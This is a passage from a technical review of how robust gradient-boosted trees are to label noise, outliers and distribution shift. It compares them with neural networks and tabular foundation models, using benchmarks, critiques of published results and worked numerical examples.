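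They also tried eight variants of finding the wrong labels during training and either removing or changing them. At 30% noise, the best variant improved accuracy on Adult by less than 0.2 percentage points. On Covertype, a table of forest types, all eight reduced accuracy, from 76.9% to between 72.6% and 74.6%. On a table of breast tumours, the best variant raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.0%, but the percentages imply a test set of 114 patients, so it classified only three more of them correctly. They ran each experiment only once.

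On the Adult dataset, the best detectors reportedly sorted wrong from correct labels with 99.7% accuracy at 10% noise. That figure looks doubtful, because those detectors flag a record when the model's prediction differs from its label, and the predictions of a model with about 86% accuracy should differ from roughly one correct label in seven.

### Losses that escape the theorem

The theorem does not cover losses that are not convex potentials, such as BrownBoost's non-convex loss, which in effect ignores records the model keeps getting wrong. The drawback, as with bisquare loss for numerical outcomes, is that it may also ignore correctly labeled records that are hard to classify.

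Another candidate is the unhinged loss, φ(z) = 1 − z, which van Rooyen and colleagues proposed in 2015. It is convex but falls below zero for large margins, so it does not meet the theorem's conditions. Because φ(z) + φ(−z) is always 2, flipping labels with probability η only multiplies the part of the loss that depends on the model by 1 − 2η. The best model is therefore the same with and without noise, and it classifies all four points above correctly.

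Long and Servedio, the original critics, reply in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) that the same model can be equally bad with and without noise. Their example again has only positive labels. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 1), and half at (0.05, −0.1). A positive weight on the first coordinate alone classifies all of it correctly. But the unhinged loss makes the weights proportional to the average point, (0.29, 0.20). The score at the third location is then proportional to 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.1 × 0.20 = −0.006, so the model misclassifies half of the data even though every label is correct.

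The unhinged loss suits boosting badly because its gradient is the same whatever the model predicts. Misclassified examples therefore get no extra weight, and each round can return the same weak classifier as the last. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

### Robust Minimax Boosting

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, October 2025) proposes a method that doesn't use a conventional loss. The method looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions that roughly agree with the training data, meaning that the average of y × h(x) is nearly the same for every weak classifier h. This is equivalent to maximising the average margin while keeping every score between −½ and +½ and penalising large weights. Because the scores are bounded, a flipped label on a far-out point cannot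 produce a loss of 220.

The paper that proposes RMBoost compares it with eight other methods on eight small tabular datasets. The figures below are the average test errors of five of the nine methods.

| Method | Correct labels | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| BrownBoost | 19.9% | 22.4% |
| XGBoost with squared loss | 21.4% | 23.3% |
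| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% |

Flipping 10% of the labels added three to four percentage points to the error of AdaBoost and LogitBoost, a noticeable increase that still left them far more accurate than random guessing. BrownBoost and XGBoost with squared loss lost less accuracy to noise, but they had less to lose because their error was higher on correct labels, and they ended up no better. On a dataset of diabetes patients, XGBoost with squared loss had an error of 34% both with and without noise, while AdaBoost had 27% on correct labels. The comparison does not include XGBoost with logistic loss, which most people would use.

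Label flips chosen to do harm were about twice as damaging as random ones. When Mazuelas and Álvarez flipped the labels of the 10% of examples that a reference model classified most easily, AdaBoost's error rose by 8.1 points, LogitBoost's by 6.9, and RMBoost's by between 3 and 4.

RMBoost also has a bound on the extra error that label noise can cause. With symmetric noise at a constant rate, this extra error disappears as the training data grow. The bound compares RMBoost with an ideal version of itself trained on correct labels, so it has the same gap as the guarantee for the unhinged loss. On the four points with 10% noise, the published algorithm with its default penalty puts weight only on h₁ in tables of moderate size and classifies every point correctly. Above about 28,000 records, the penalty becomes small enough for h₂ to enter, and the penalisers are misclassified again. With correct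 labels, this happens above about 18,000 records. A second bound, relative to the best possible classifier, is useful only if the weak classifiers can be combined to approximate that classifier, so it too depends on the model class. RMBoost is also slower than AdaBoost on large tables because it solves an optimisation problem in every round.

### ITBoost

*ITBoost* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) addresses a problem that all these methods share. A large error may come from a wrong label or from a correct record that is hard to classify, and the size of the error doesn't distinguish the two. ITBoost therefore tracks whether each record's error is positive or negative in each round, and measures how irregular the resulting sequence is by how poorly it compresses. The idea is that wrong labels produce erratic sequences, while hard but correct records produce regular ones. When the next tree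 is fitted, each record's weight is the size of its gradient multiplied by a trust factor, which ranges from 1 for the most regular sequence down to e⁻¹ (about 0.37) for the most irregular.

Su and colleagues report that ITBoost reached 91.8% accuracy on Jasmine, a table with 144 inputs and no added noise. Seven other methods, including XGBoost, CatBoost and the tabular foundation model TabPFN, scored between 79.2% and 83.2%. On another table, Bioresponse, ITBoost led the next best method by 11 points. When Su and colleagues added label noise to Jasmine, ITBoost kept a large lead.

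There is reason to doubt that the mechanism explains these numbers. Under logistic loss, which the theoretical analysis uses, the error y − p is positive in every round for a record labelled 1 and negative in every round for a record labelled 0. All error histories are therefore equally regular, and the trust factor cannot distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. It could do so only under a loss that lets predictions overshoot the label, such as squared loss.

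The weights also protect less than they appear to. A mislabelled record with a gradient of 0.9 and the lowest possible trust gets a weight of 0.33, while an easy, correct record with a gradient of 0.1 and full trust gets 0.1. Ordinary boosting would weight the two equally. The lead of 9 to 11 points on tables without added noise is surprisingly large for a method meant to discount wrong labels, so others need to replicate it.

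Su and colleagues restrict their claims to random noise. Systematic errors, such as those from a branch that always records late payments as defaults, produce regular histories, and so do correct but hard records. Su and colleagues point out that no method can tell the two apart using the training data alone, so the lender would need some loans with verified outcomes.

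## Boosted trees compared with neural networks

An analyst worried about shift or bad records can replace the boosted trees with a neural network instead of changing the loss or cleaning the labels. Researchers have compared the two many times, but they use "robust" for at least three different properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three meanings of "more robust"

People call a model more robust if it performs better on OOD data, if it has a smaller shift gap, or if its performance drops less when the training data contains bad records. Suppose a lender trains three models on loans from one town, then tests them on other loans from that town (ID) and on loans from a new town (OOD). It then flips 10% of the training labels, retrains the models and tests them again on the ID loans.

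| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Shift gap | ID accuracy after label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 85% |
| Cautious network | 82% | 78% | 4 points | 81% |
| Always predict repayment | 76% | 76% | 0 points | 76% |

The boosted trees are the most accurate model in all three tests, even though they have the largest shift gap and lose the most accuracy to the wrong labels. The rule that always predicts repayment has no shift gap and loses no accuracy to the wrong labels because it does not learn from the data.

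The lender should compare the models' OOD accuracy when choosing one for the new town. The shift gap measures how far a test in the first town overstates performance in the second, which is useful for planning. Part of the gap can also arise because outcomes in the new town are harder to predict, just as outcomes became harder to predict when the lender's share of self-employed borrowers rose.

### TableShift

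Gardner and colleagues published the first large comparison under shift in 2023. Their benchmark, TableShift, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In each task, the OOD test records differ from the training records in one known respect, such as the pupils' school or the patients' type of insurance. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a plain neural network, five networks designed for tables, and ten methods designed to withstand shift. For each method and task, they tried 100 settings and kept the one most accurate on ID validation data.

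No method consistently outperformed the boosted trees on ID or OOD data. Some of the methods designed for shift had smaller gaps, but only because they were less accurate on ID data. None of the methods eliminated the gap. Methods designed for changes in outcome frequency often lowered both ID and OOD accuracy. All ten methods designed for shift were built on neural networks, so the comparison doesn't test whether the same ideas would help boosted trees.

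ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. This suggests that improving a model on ordinary held-out data usually helps under shift too, but the figure pools easy tasks with hard ones, so part of the correlation may reflect differences in task difficulty.

| Task | Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 90% | 85% |
| Easy | B | 88% | 87% |
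| Hard | A | 70% | 60% |
| Hard | B | 68% | 62% |

The correlation over these four rows is 0.98 because every model does better on the easy task, but within each task the model with the better ID accuracy has the worse OOD accuracy. When Liu and colleagues looked at one pair of datasets at a time, ID accuracy sometimes predicted OOD accuracy well and sometimes hardly at all. An analyst choosing between two models for one task should therefore not rely on the 0.81.

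Gardner and colleagues included a task in the benchmark only if well-tuned standard models had a statistically significant shift gap on it. The gap of the best tuned boosted model ranged from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in another region, to 34.49, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer the next question correctly. The median was 5.12. These figures overstate the typical gap because tasks on which the standard models had no significant gap were left out. If anything, this selection should have favoured the competing methods, but they still did not outperform the boosted trees.

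### Accuracy in the worst group

A year before TableShift, *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared models by their accuracy on the group where they performed worst. It divided each of eight datasets into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex.

Worst-group accuracy matters for distribution shift because overall accuracy can't fall below it when only the mix of groups changes. Suppose a model's accuracy is 92%, 90%, 88% and 81% in four groups. Its overall accuracy in any new mix is a weighted average of these numbers, so it will be at least 81% as long as the accuracy within each group stays the same.

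The study covered 17 kinds of model and more than 340,000 configurations. They included networks trained by distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises not the average loss but the loss on the worst mix of the data within set limits. One version, Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group. Boosted trees and random forests matched or exceeded all the robust and fairness methods in worst-group accuracy, except on two datasets where another method scored slightly higher, though not significantly so. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than the robust networks, both overall and in the worst group. The tree models were also less sensitive to their settings and needed less computation to train.

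All four groups appeared in the training data, so these results only cover a new mix of familiar groups. Unlike TableShift's results, they don't show how well a model would predict for a group absent from the training data.

### Data that change over time

In many applications, the test records come from a later period than the training records. TabReD, a benchmark of eight datasets, covers this case. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025) reports that earlier work on TabReD found that the neural network TabM coped well with shift over time. Cai and Ye's previous paper, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), found that boosted trees remained competitive under an improved training procedure.

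Cai and Ye then looked for a way to adapt networks to the date. They note that the same value can mean different things at different times. Suppose the average income in a table rises from €30,000 to €40,000 over ten years, and the standard deviation from €10,000 to €13,300. An income of €45,000 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average at the start and only 0.4 above it at the end. Their method lets the network transform each input x according to the date t:

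x̃ = γ(t) × YJ(x; λ(t)) + β(t)

YJ is the Yeo-Johnson transformation, which can make a skewed distribution more symmetric and leaves x unchanged when λ = 1. The network learns how γ, β and λ depend on the date. In the income example, it could set γ to 1 divided by that year's standard deviation, and β to minus that year's average divided by the same standard deviation. The model would then receive each income as its position relative to other incomes from the same year.

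The table shows the average rank of eight of the 20 methods over the eight datasets, where 1 is best.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabM with date-dependent inputs | 3.50 |
| CatBoost | 4.38 |
| TabM with the date as an extra input | 5.13 |
| XGBoost | 6.38 |
| TabM | 7.25 |
| LightGBM | 7.38 |
| Plain network with date-dependent inputs | 11.00 |
| Plain network | 16.00 |

Without adaptation to time, CatBoost and XGBoost ranked ahead of every network, including TabM. With adaptation, TabM ranked first, but its lead over CatBoost was small. It beat CatBoost on five datasets, lost on two and tied on one. On one of the two it lost, the adapted TabM had an AUC of 0.846, compared with 0.862 for CatBoost and 0.551 for the plain network. The choice among networks can therefore matter more than the choice between networks and trees.

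Cai and Ye did not adapt the boosted models to the date. An analyst could do something similar for trees by dividing each income by that year's average before fitting, much as Islam and Mohammed scaled their sales series. This can affect the trees because the divisor differs from year to year, which changes the order of records from different years. The comparison therefore shows that adapting to the date is useful, but not whether it helps networks more than it would help trees.

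### Foundation models

Tabular foundation models are now the strongest competitors of boosted trees on small tables. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) pretrained the second version of the TabPFN network on about 130 million synthetic tables. They hid some of the outcomes in each table, and the network learned to predict them from the other rows. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN outperformed boosted trees they had tuned for four hours.

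The hidden rows in each synthetic table came from the same random process as the visible ones. Such pretraining rewards accurate ID prediction, so there is no obvious reason it should teach a model to handle shift. Hollmann and colleagues list data drift as future work.

The broadest test so far is BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets and 11 models that *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces. Its researchers chose how to split each dataset according to how people would use the model:

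- a random split, if new records will resemble the old ones;
- a temporal split, which tests on records later than the training data;
- a grouped split, which keeps all records from one source together, such as a hospital or a customer, so that the model is tested on sources it has not seen.

The foundation models were significantly better than both boosted trees and conventional networks on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best competitor on another 20%. They did worse on temporal, grouped and large data, and on tables with many columns or with categorical inputs that take many values.

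These properties often occur together. For example, 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the rank of the best foundation model from all the properties at once. Only grouped splits and more than 100,000 training rows predicted a significantly worse rank. Temporal splits had no significant effect once the linear model accounted for size, though they could still have an effect too small to detect in 142 datasets.

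So a lender with 20,000 past loans has reason to try a foundation model for next year's applicants, but less reason to expect it to perform best at newly opened branches. The models that did better on grouped data included conventional networks such as RealMLP and TabM as well as boosted trees, so the result doesn't favour trees in particular. BeyondArena ranks models by test performance and does not report shift gaps, so a foundation model can rank lower on a grouped split even if its accuracy barely falls, as long as other models do better.

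The set-up probably put the foundation models at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers tuned the conventional models and combined several versions of each, but ran the foundation models without tuning. They also preprocessed the grouped data, for example by removing the column that identifies the hospital. TabPFN-2.6 performed substantially better without this preprocessing, so the benchmark understates how well it handles grouped data.

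The team includes developers of RealMLP and of two of the foundation models tested, TabPFN and TabICLv2. Four members are affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that develops tabular foundation models. These ties are a reason for caution about the favourable results, but they make the unfavourable results on large and grouped data more credible, since those run against the team's interests.

The choice of split strongly affected the rankings. When the researchers split two of the grouped datasets at random, the order of the models agreed only moderately with the correct order (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means the same order). A lender that compares models on randomly held-out loans may therefore pick the wrong one for its new branches.

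In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues directly measured the shift gap for nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks: repayment of home-equity credit lines, voting, and lead levels in children's blood. They conclude that all nine degraded under shift, with gaps in AUC between 0.003 and 0.060, but their breakdown by type of pretraining includes a few cases in which a model did slightly better on the OOD data. Two of the nine models needed too much computing power for the voting data.

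These gaps are not comparable to the much larger loss of 22.58 points of accuracy that boosted trees had on the home-equity task. Outcome frequency changes greatly in that task, and this kind of label shift can sharply reduce accuracy while leaving AUC unchanged. The task also has only 278 ID test records, so sampling error alone could move an AUC of about 0.72 by up to 0.06 in either direction. Loza and colleagues did not run boosted trees under the same conditions, so their results do not show whether foundation models lose less.

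They also compare models pretrained on real tables with models pretrained on synthetic ones, and find no difference in robustness. This comparison is unreliable because they count TabPFN v2 among the models pretrained on real tables, but Hollmann and colleagues pretrained it only on synthetic ones.

### How networks extrapolate

Benchmarks rarely show what happens when an input is far outside the training range, but for ordinary networks there is a theory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied ReLU networks and proved that outside the training data, the prediction f soon follows a straight line in any direction away from the origin. If v is the direction, t the distance already travelled and h a further step, then as t grows

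f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β × h

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data, and the network's slope approaches it at a rate of 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network, squared loss, and gradient descent in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

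Hein and colleagues' argument about confidence far from the data also relies on a network becoming linear, but it only implies that this happens eventually. Xu and colleagues show that it happens close to the training data, where most practical extrapolation takes place.

For the six flats, the theory predicts that a network will roughly continue the slope it learned near 90 square metres, while boosted trees stay at €1,400. If the network also predicts €1,400 at 90 square metres and adds €14.29 for each further square metre, it predicts €2,971 for a flat of 200 square metres. Which model is more accurate depends on how rents change above 90 square metres.

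| Rent above 90 m² | True rent at 200 m² | Error of the trees | Error of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by €14.29 per m² | €2,971 | −€1,571 | €0 |
| Rises by €10 per m² | €2,500 | −€1,100 | +€471 |
| Rises by €5 per m² | €1,950 | −€550 | +€1,021 |
| Stays the same | €1,400 | €0 | +€1,571 |
| Falls by €2 per m² | €1,180 | +€220 | +€1,791 |

The network's prediction is closer than the trees' if the true rent rises at more than half the rate the network predicts. If the rent rises more slowly than that or falls, the trees are closer. This holds at any distance from the training data, because both errors grow in proportion to that distance. The training data don't determine which case applies, as with the flat that had both a balcony and parking.

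Xu and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. The networks extrapolated well when the true relation was linear, but poorly when it was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, a network learns a linear relation everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In the experiments, errors on linear relations were much larger when some inputs took only positive values or one input never varied.

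Real tables often don't meet this condition. For example, large flats usually have more rooms, so a table may contain no small flats with many rooms. The network's slope in that direction can then be wrong even if rent is a linear function of both inputs. If every training flat has a lift, the data also don't determine how the network's prediction changes for a flat without one. Boosted trees cannot split on an input that never varies, so they predictably ignore the lift, which is wrong if tenants value one.

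The theorem doesn't cover new combinations of familiar values. Most queries in TabularMath were of this kind, and some networks did about as badly on that benchmark as the trees. The theorem also applies only to networks with ReLU units. The output of tanh units levels off for large inputs, so tanh networks, like trees, eventually predict a constant as inputs move away from the data. In Xu and colleagues' tests, networks generally extrapolated well only when the shape of their activation function resembled the true relation.

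### Outliers and uninformative columns

Boosted trees have an advantage over plain networks when the inputs contain extreme values, because trees use only the order of each input's values, whereas networks use their size. Suppose a table holds 1,000 incomes with an average of €40,000 and a standard deviation of €10,000, and someone enters one income of €40,000 as €4 million. The standard deviation rises to about €126,000. Analysts usually divide inputs by their standard deviation before training a network, so two borrowers whose incomes differ by €10,000 would differ by 0.08 units instead of 1. The network then has to learn much steeper slopes to tell them apart.

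Hollmann and colleagues tested this by corrupting real tables. Each cell had a 2% chance of being multiplied by a random number between zero and an upper limit, which they varied. In a table with 20 columns, this changes at least one value in about a third of the rows. In another test, they added columns of shuffled values that carry no information about the outcome. The plain network's performance dropped in both tests, but TabPFN was no more vulnerable than the other methods, which included CatBoost, so not every neural network shares the plain network's weakness. Hollmann and colleagues did not test wrong class labels.

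Part of TabPFN's resistance may come from how its software prepares the data. The software averages several predictions, each made from a differently prepared copy of the table. One available preparation replaces input values with their quantiles, which depend only on order and so give the network some of the protection that trees have. Another removes values more than 12 standard deviations from the average, but it catches few outliers when there are many, because they inflate the standard deviation. If 2% of the values in a column are equally extreme, each lies only 7 standard deviations from the average, and none are removed.

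Neither preparation of the inputs affects an extreme outcome. TabPFN's predictions approximate Bayesian predictions with a prior based on the pretraining tables, so its response to a vertical outlier should depend on the kinds of error in those tables. Take the earlier group of 20 similar records, 19 with an outcome of 0 and one with 1,000. A Bayesian model that allows only for normally distributed noise of a fixed size predicts about 50, like a boosted model with squared loss. One that allows for an occasional gross error predicts about 0. Hollmann and colleagues added normal noise at every step of generating a table, but later steps can stretch it into more extreme values, so the description of the pretraining data alone isn't enough to tell whether TabPFN's prediction would be closer to 50 or 0.

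Other evidence comes from natural differences between datasets. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 methods on 176 classification datasets and looked for dataset properties that predicted which would perform best. Boosted trees did better than networks on datasets with skewed or heavy-tailed inputs and on larger datasets. CatBoost had the best average rank, 5.5, on the 98 datasets that nearly all methods could handle, followed by the first version of TabPFN with 5.9, XGBoost with 6.9 and the best conventional network with 7.7. But on about a third of the datasets, lightly tuning CatBoost improved the results more than choosing between boosted trees and networks did.

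The finding about heavy tails fits the explanation that trees ignore the size of extreme inputs, but it is a correlation. Tables with heavy-tailed inputs may differ from others in many ways, and most of their extreme values are presumably correct. McElfresh and colleagues also found that CatBoost did worse, relative to the other methods, on tables whose inputs varied a lot in ways unrelated to the outcome. Boosted trees can therefore tolerate extreme values and still have trouble with irrelevant inputs.

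*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on a much larger scale, with 3,030 datasets and untuned models. Of the 1,815 datasets that TabPFN could handle, boosted trees performed best on 31.6%, conventional networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The inputs had an average skewness of 0.80 on the datasets where boosted trees performed best, compared with 0.65 where conventional networks did and 0.63 where TabPFN did.

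Jiang and colleagues conclude that trees are more robust to both skewed and heavy-tailed inputs. Their results support the claim about skew but not the one about heavy tails, which they measured by kurtosis, because the difference in kurtosis was not statistically significant. Before training, they had also clipped most numerical columns, raising values below the 5th percentile to the 5th and lowering values above the 95th to the 95th. This removed the extreme values on which trees should have the greatest advantage, so the near-tie is weak evidence of how the three kinds of model would compare on a table full of typing errors.

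## Does standard boosting have any built-in defence?

Boosted trees tolerate extreme inputs better than plain neural networks do, but their other failures invite a sweeping conclusion: that standard gradient boosting has no built-in defence against distribution shift or contamination. "Standard" here means XGBoost with its default settings, or a similar package. The argument has five premises:

1. The objective averages over the training records and ignores the records the model will meet in use.
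2. The default regression loss lets one record's gradient grow without limit.
3. Greedy splitting favours large errors.
4. The fitted model keeps no account of where the training data were dense.
5. The usual settings limit the model's complexity, not the influence of a single record.

Each premise is mostly true, but each faces an objection that narrows the conclusion.

### What Friedman meant by "highly robust"

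In the paper that introduced gradient boosting, Friedman calls the squared-loss version "disastrous" under very heavy-tailed noise, where it explained only about 5% of the variation in the true relation. XGBoost uses squared loss by default. Friedman's abstract also calls boosted regression trees "highly robust", which seems to contradict the premise about unlimited gradients, but in the body of the paper he uses those words for the version with absolute loss, whose leaf values are medians.

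Friedman's gradient boosting can be called robust in two senses. In every version, the size of an extreme input has no effect as long as the order of the inputs stays the same. The absolute-loss version also limits the effect of extreme outcomes. Friedman's paper calls that version "completely robust" against outlying outcomes, which is too strong, because two bad records in a leaf of three can move its median anywhere. Neither sense covers distribution shift, and Friedman's simulations drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs.

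Squared loss also does less damage when the outliers are milder. Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from other measurements, many of which were skewed and had many outliers. With six leaves per tree, squared loss gave an average absolute error 0.48 times that of the best constant prediction, compared with 0.44 for absolute loss and 0.43 for Huber loss. On data from a shopper survey, which had no outliers, the three versions performed almost equally well.

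The premise does not apply to yes-or-no outcomes, because a gradient under logistic loss never exceeds 1. Friedman's version for such outcomes also has an accidental defence. To save time, it can skip the records with the smallest Hessians when it fits a tree. If the model gives a record a 99% chance of being positive, the Hessian is 0.0099 whatever the label, so the algorithm may skip the record even if it is labelled negative. But Friedman also offers another measure of influence for choosing which records to skip, and it gives a record like this a very large weight, so the algorithm keeps it.

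### What the training average leaves out

The boosting objective contains only training records, which is enough under some kinds of shift. A lender's model that has learned each group's default rate stays correct when only the mix of borrowers changes. Under concept shift, the default rates themselves change, and no method can learn the new rates from old outcomes alone, so this weakness is not specific to boosting.

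The average loss determines which errors the trees correct first. Suppose a table holds 990 records from a common group and 10 from a rare one. Correcting a group's average error reduces the loss roughly in proportion to the number of records times the square of that error. The rare group's error must be about ten times as large for its correction to reduce the loss as much. If the rare group later becomes common, the model may be least accurate on the records that now matter most. Importance weights can change which errors the trees correct first, but the analyst has to supply them.

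The model also doesn't use the density of the training data when it predicts. Constant extrapolation is arguably a defence because it limits the size of some errors, but it gives the lender no warning that an income of €10 million is unlike anything in the training file.

### How greedy splits contain an error

Ju and Salibián-Barrera call boosting "intrinsically greedy" because each step tries to reduce the training loss as much as possible. Boosting therefore favours splits that reduce extreme errors. But those splits can also isolate an outlier from the rest of the data, which isn't possible when fitting a straight line.

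Suppose the rent of the 40-square-metre flat in the six-flat example is mistyped as €7,000. The boosted model eventually recovers the other five rents, but a least-squares line fitted to the same data slopes downwards by about €31 per square metre.

| Size (m²) | Correct rent or trend | Least-squares line | Boosted trees, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | €600 | €2,971 | €600 |
| 40 | €700 | €2,664 | €7,000 |
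| 90 | €1,400 | €1,129 | €1,400 |
| 200 | €3,000 | −€2,250 | €1,400 |

Greedy splitting is a partial defence if boosting runs long enough and correct records lie on both sides of a bad one. A bad record at the edge of the data still determines every prediction beyond it.

### What the standard settings limit

In the documentation of XGBoost, the developers describe most of the settings below as ways to prevent overfitting or make the model more conservative.

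| Setting | XGBoost default | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 0.3 | Large effects from a single tree | Repeated fitting of the same outlier |
| Row sampling | Off | Dependence on the same rows in every round | Outliers that return in later samples |
| Minimum leaf size | Hessians sum to 1 | Very small leaves | Isolation by overlapping leaves |
| λ penalty | 1 | Large values in small leaves | Later trees that make up the difference |
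| Tree depth | 6 | Complicated combinations of inputs | Outliers that one input can isolate |
| Cap on leaf values | Off | Unlimited steps | Errors of ordinary size, a distorted starting value |
| Early stopping | Off | Fitting noise that held-out data lack | Errors that held-out data share |
| Monotonic constraints | Off | Predictions that move in an impossible direction | Errors in the permitted direction |

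Suppose one record has an error of 1,000 and gets its own leaf in every tree that uses it. The next table shows how much of that error the model learns in 100 rounds, and what happens if the error is ten times as large. The step size is 0.1 and λ is 0 unless the row gives another value.

| Setting | Learned from an error of 1,000 | Learned from an error of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No other protection | 1,000 | 10,000 |
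| Step size 0.01 | 634 | 6,340 |
| Half the rows in each round | 995 | 9,948 |
| λ = 1 | 994 | 9,941 |
| λ = 100 | 94 | 943 |
| Leaf values capped at 40 | 400 | 400 |

**Shrinkage.** Analysts who use a smaller step size also fit more trees, which can undo its apparent protection against outliers. In Friedman's comparison of step sizes, the best squared-loss model at a step size of 0.03 had 855 trees. After that many rounds, the model would fit an isolated outlier almost exactly.

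Setting the λ penalty to 1 halves the value of a one-record leaf but reduces that of a 20-record leaf by only 5%. The penalty therefore affects isolated records most, as a defence against outliers should. At λ = 100, the model learns 9% of an isolated error in 100 rounds, and 81% of an error that 20 neighbouring records share. But the 9% applies even to an error of a million, and the percentage rises if training continues.

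The γ penalty, a minimum gain for each split, blocks useful splits more readily than splits that isolate outliers. With γ = 1,000 and λ = 1, XGBoost rejects a split that would correct 20 records that are each off by 10, because the gain before γ is only about 950. It accepts a split that isolates the error of 1,000, because the gain is about 250,000.

Friedman (2002) added row sampling to boosting, so that each round trains on a new random subsample of the rows, drawn without replacement. If each subsample contains half the rows, an outlier enters about 50 of 100 rounds. At a step size of 0.1, those rounds reduce its error to 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of the initial value, so the model still fits the outlier almost exactly.

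Sampling does not reduce the average effect on neighbours either. When an outlier of 1,000 shares a leaf with 19 zeros, about half the samples contain it, along with nine or ten of the zeros. The leaf's average is about 100 in those rounds and 0 in the others, so the mean across rounds is about 50, the same as without sampling.

XGBoost also offers gradient-based sampling, which is more likely to select rows with larger gradients. Under squared loss, a row with an error of 1,000 gets about 100 times the sampling weight of a row with an error of 10. The outlier is then in nearly every sample, so sampling no longer even delays its effect on the model.

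**Minimum leaf size.** A larger minimum leaf size dilutes an outlier at the edge of the data, where overlapping leaves cannot isolate a record. An error of 1,000 in one record can raise the outermost prediction by 50 with LightGBM's default minimum of 20 records per leaf, but only by 5 with a minimum of 200. However, the larger minimum spreads the error over ten times as many records, and it also dilutes a genuine group of 50 unusual records at the edge.

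Shallow trees can stop a model from memorising a record if the inputs take few values, but the record's error then affects more of the other predictions. Suppose 100 flats are divided equally into those with only a balcony, only parking, both, and neither. All have the same true rent, but one flat with both amenities has a recorded rent that is €1,000 too high. Trees with two levels of splits raise the prediction for the 25 flats with both by €40 and leave the rest unchanged. Stumps, which split only once, have to add a fixed amount for each amenity, so they raise the prediction by €30 for flats with both and €10 for flats with one, and lower it by €10 for flats with neither.

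**A cap on leaf values** is the setting that comes closest to a real defence. If no leaf value can exceed 40 in absolute value, 100 trees with a step size of 0.1 can move a prediction by at most 0.1 × 100 × 40 = 400 from its starting value, however extreme an outcome is. But the cap must be high enough to allow ordinary predictions, so the model still learns an error of 300 in an outcome almost completely.

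The cap also does not apply to the starting value, which is usually the mean. If one rent in a table of 1,000 is €1 million too high, the mean rises by €1,000. The capped trees can lower the other predictions by only €400, so in this case the cap makes the damage worse. An analyst who uses the cap should start from the median, which XGBoost permits. The cap is off by default, and the developers recommend it for a different purpose, logistic regression with very unequal classes.

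**Monotonic constraints** prevent the prediction from falling (or from rising) as an input increases. In the earlier example, a flat of 30 square metres with a rent of €600 was entered as 300 square metres. Without a constraint, the model eventually predicts €600 for a flat of 200 square metres. If predicted rents may not fall with size, stumps settle on €1,125 for everything above 60 square metres, which is the average rent of the four flats with the largest recorded sizes. That is better for the flat of 200 square metres, though still far below the trend, and worse for the flats of 70 to 90. The constraint doesn't protect against errors in the permitted direction, such as a rent of €14,000 entered for the largest flat.

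Aragón Mladosich and Croux in effect tested several protections together, since their squared-loss models used stumps, a median start, and the default λ and minimum leaf weight. Contamination still clearly raised the test error. They did not use row sampling or the leaf cap, so it is still unclear how much a well-chosen cap would have helped.

### Validation data with the same faults

Early stopping and the choice of every other setting depend on held-out records. If an analyst draws those records at random from the training file, they contain the same kinds of error and come from the same period as the rest of the file.

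Suppose similar flats all have a true rent of €1,000, but 5% of the recorded rents in both the training and held-out data have an extra zero. Under squared loss, the best prediction for the training records is €1,450.

| Prediction | Root mean squared error, held-out data | Mean absolute error, held-out data | Error for a correctly recorded flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €2,012 | €450 | €0 |
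| €1,450 | €1,962 | €855 | €450 |

When the validation records are contaminated, squared error selects the prediction that is wrong for every flat, while absolute error selects the right one. An analyst who cannot clean the held-out data should therefore at least score the model by absolute error. This works only while contaminated records are a minority among similar records.

Random validation is even less useful for detecting distribution shift. Before the local employer closes, the lender's held-out salaried borrowers default at 4%, as the model predicts. The rate rises to 9.3% after the closure, but no metric can show this because every held-out loan predates the closure.

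### Holding out later records or whole groups

Validation on later records can reveal a change that is already under way. *TabReD* (2024), the benchmark paper, compares random and time-based test sets of equal size. Random splits tended to overstate performance, and XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on time-based splits. The paper suggests that boosted trees may be less robust to shift, or may exploit leakage over time. For example, if delivery orders are split at random, a model can train on some orders from a snowy Tuesday and be tested on others from the same day, but it has no such same-day data for next month's orders. Even so, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9 on the time-based tests, ahead of every individual network but behind an ensemble of networks at 2.4.

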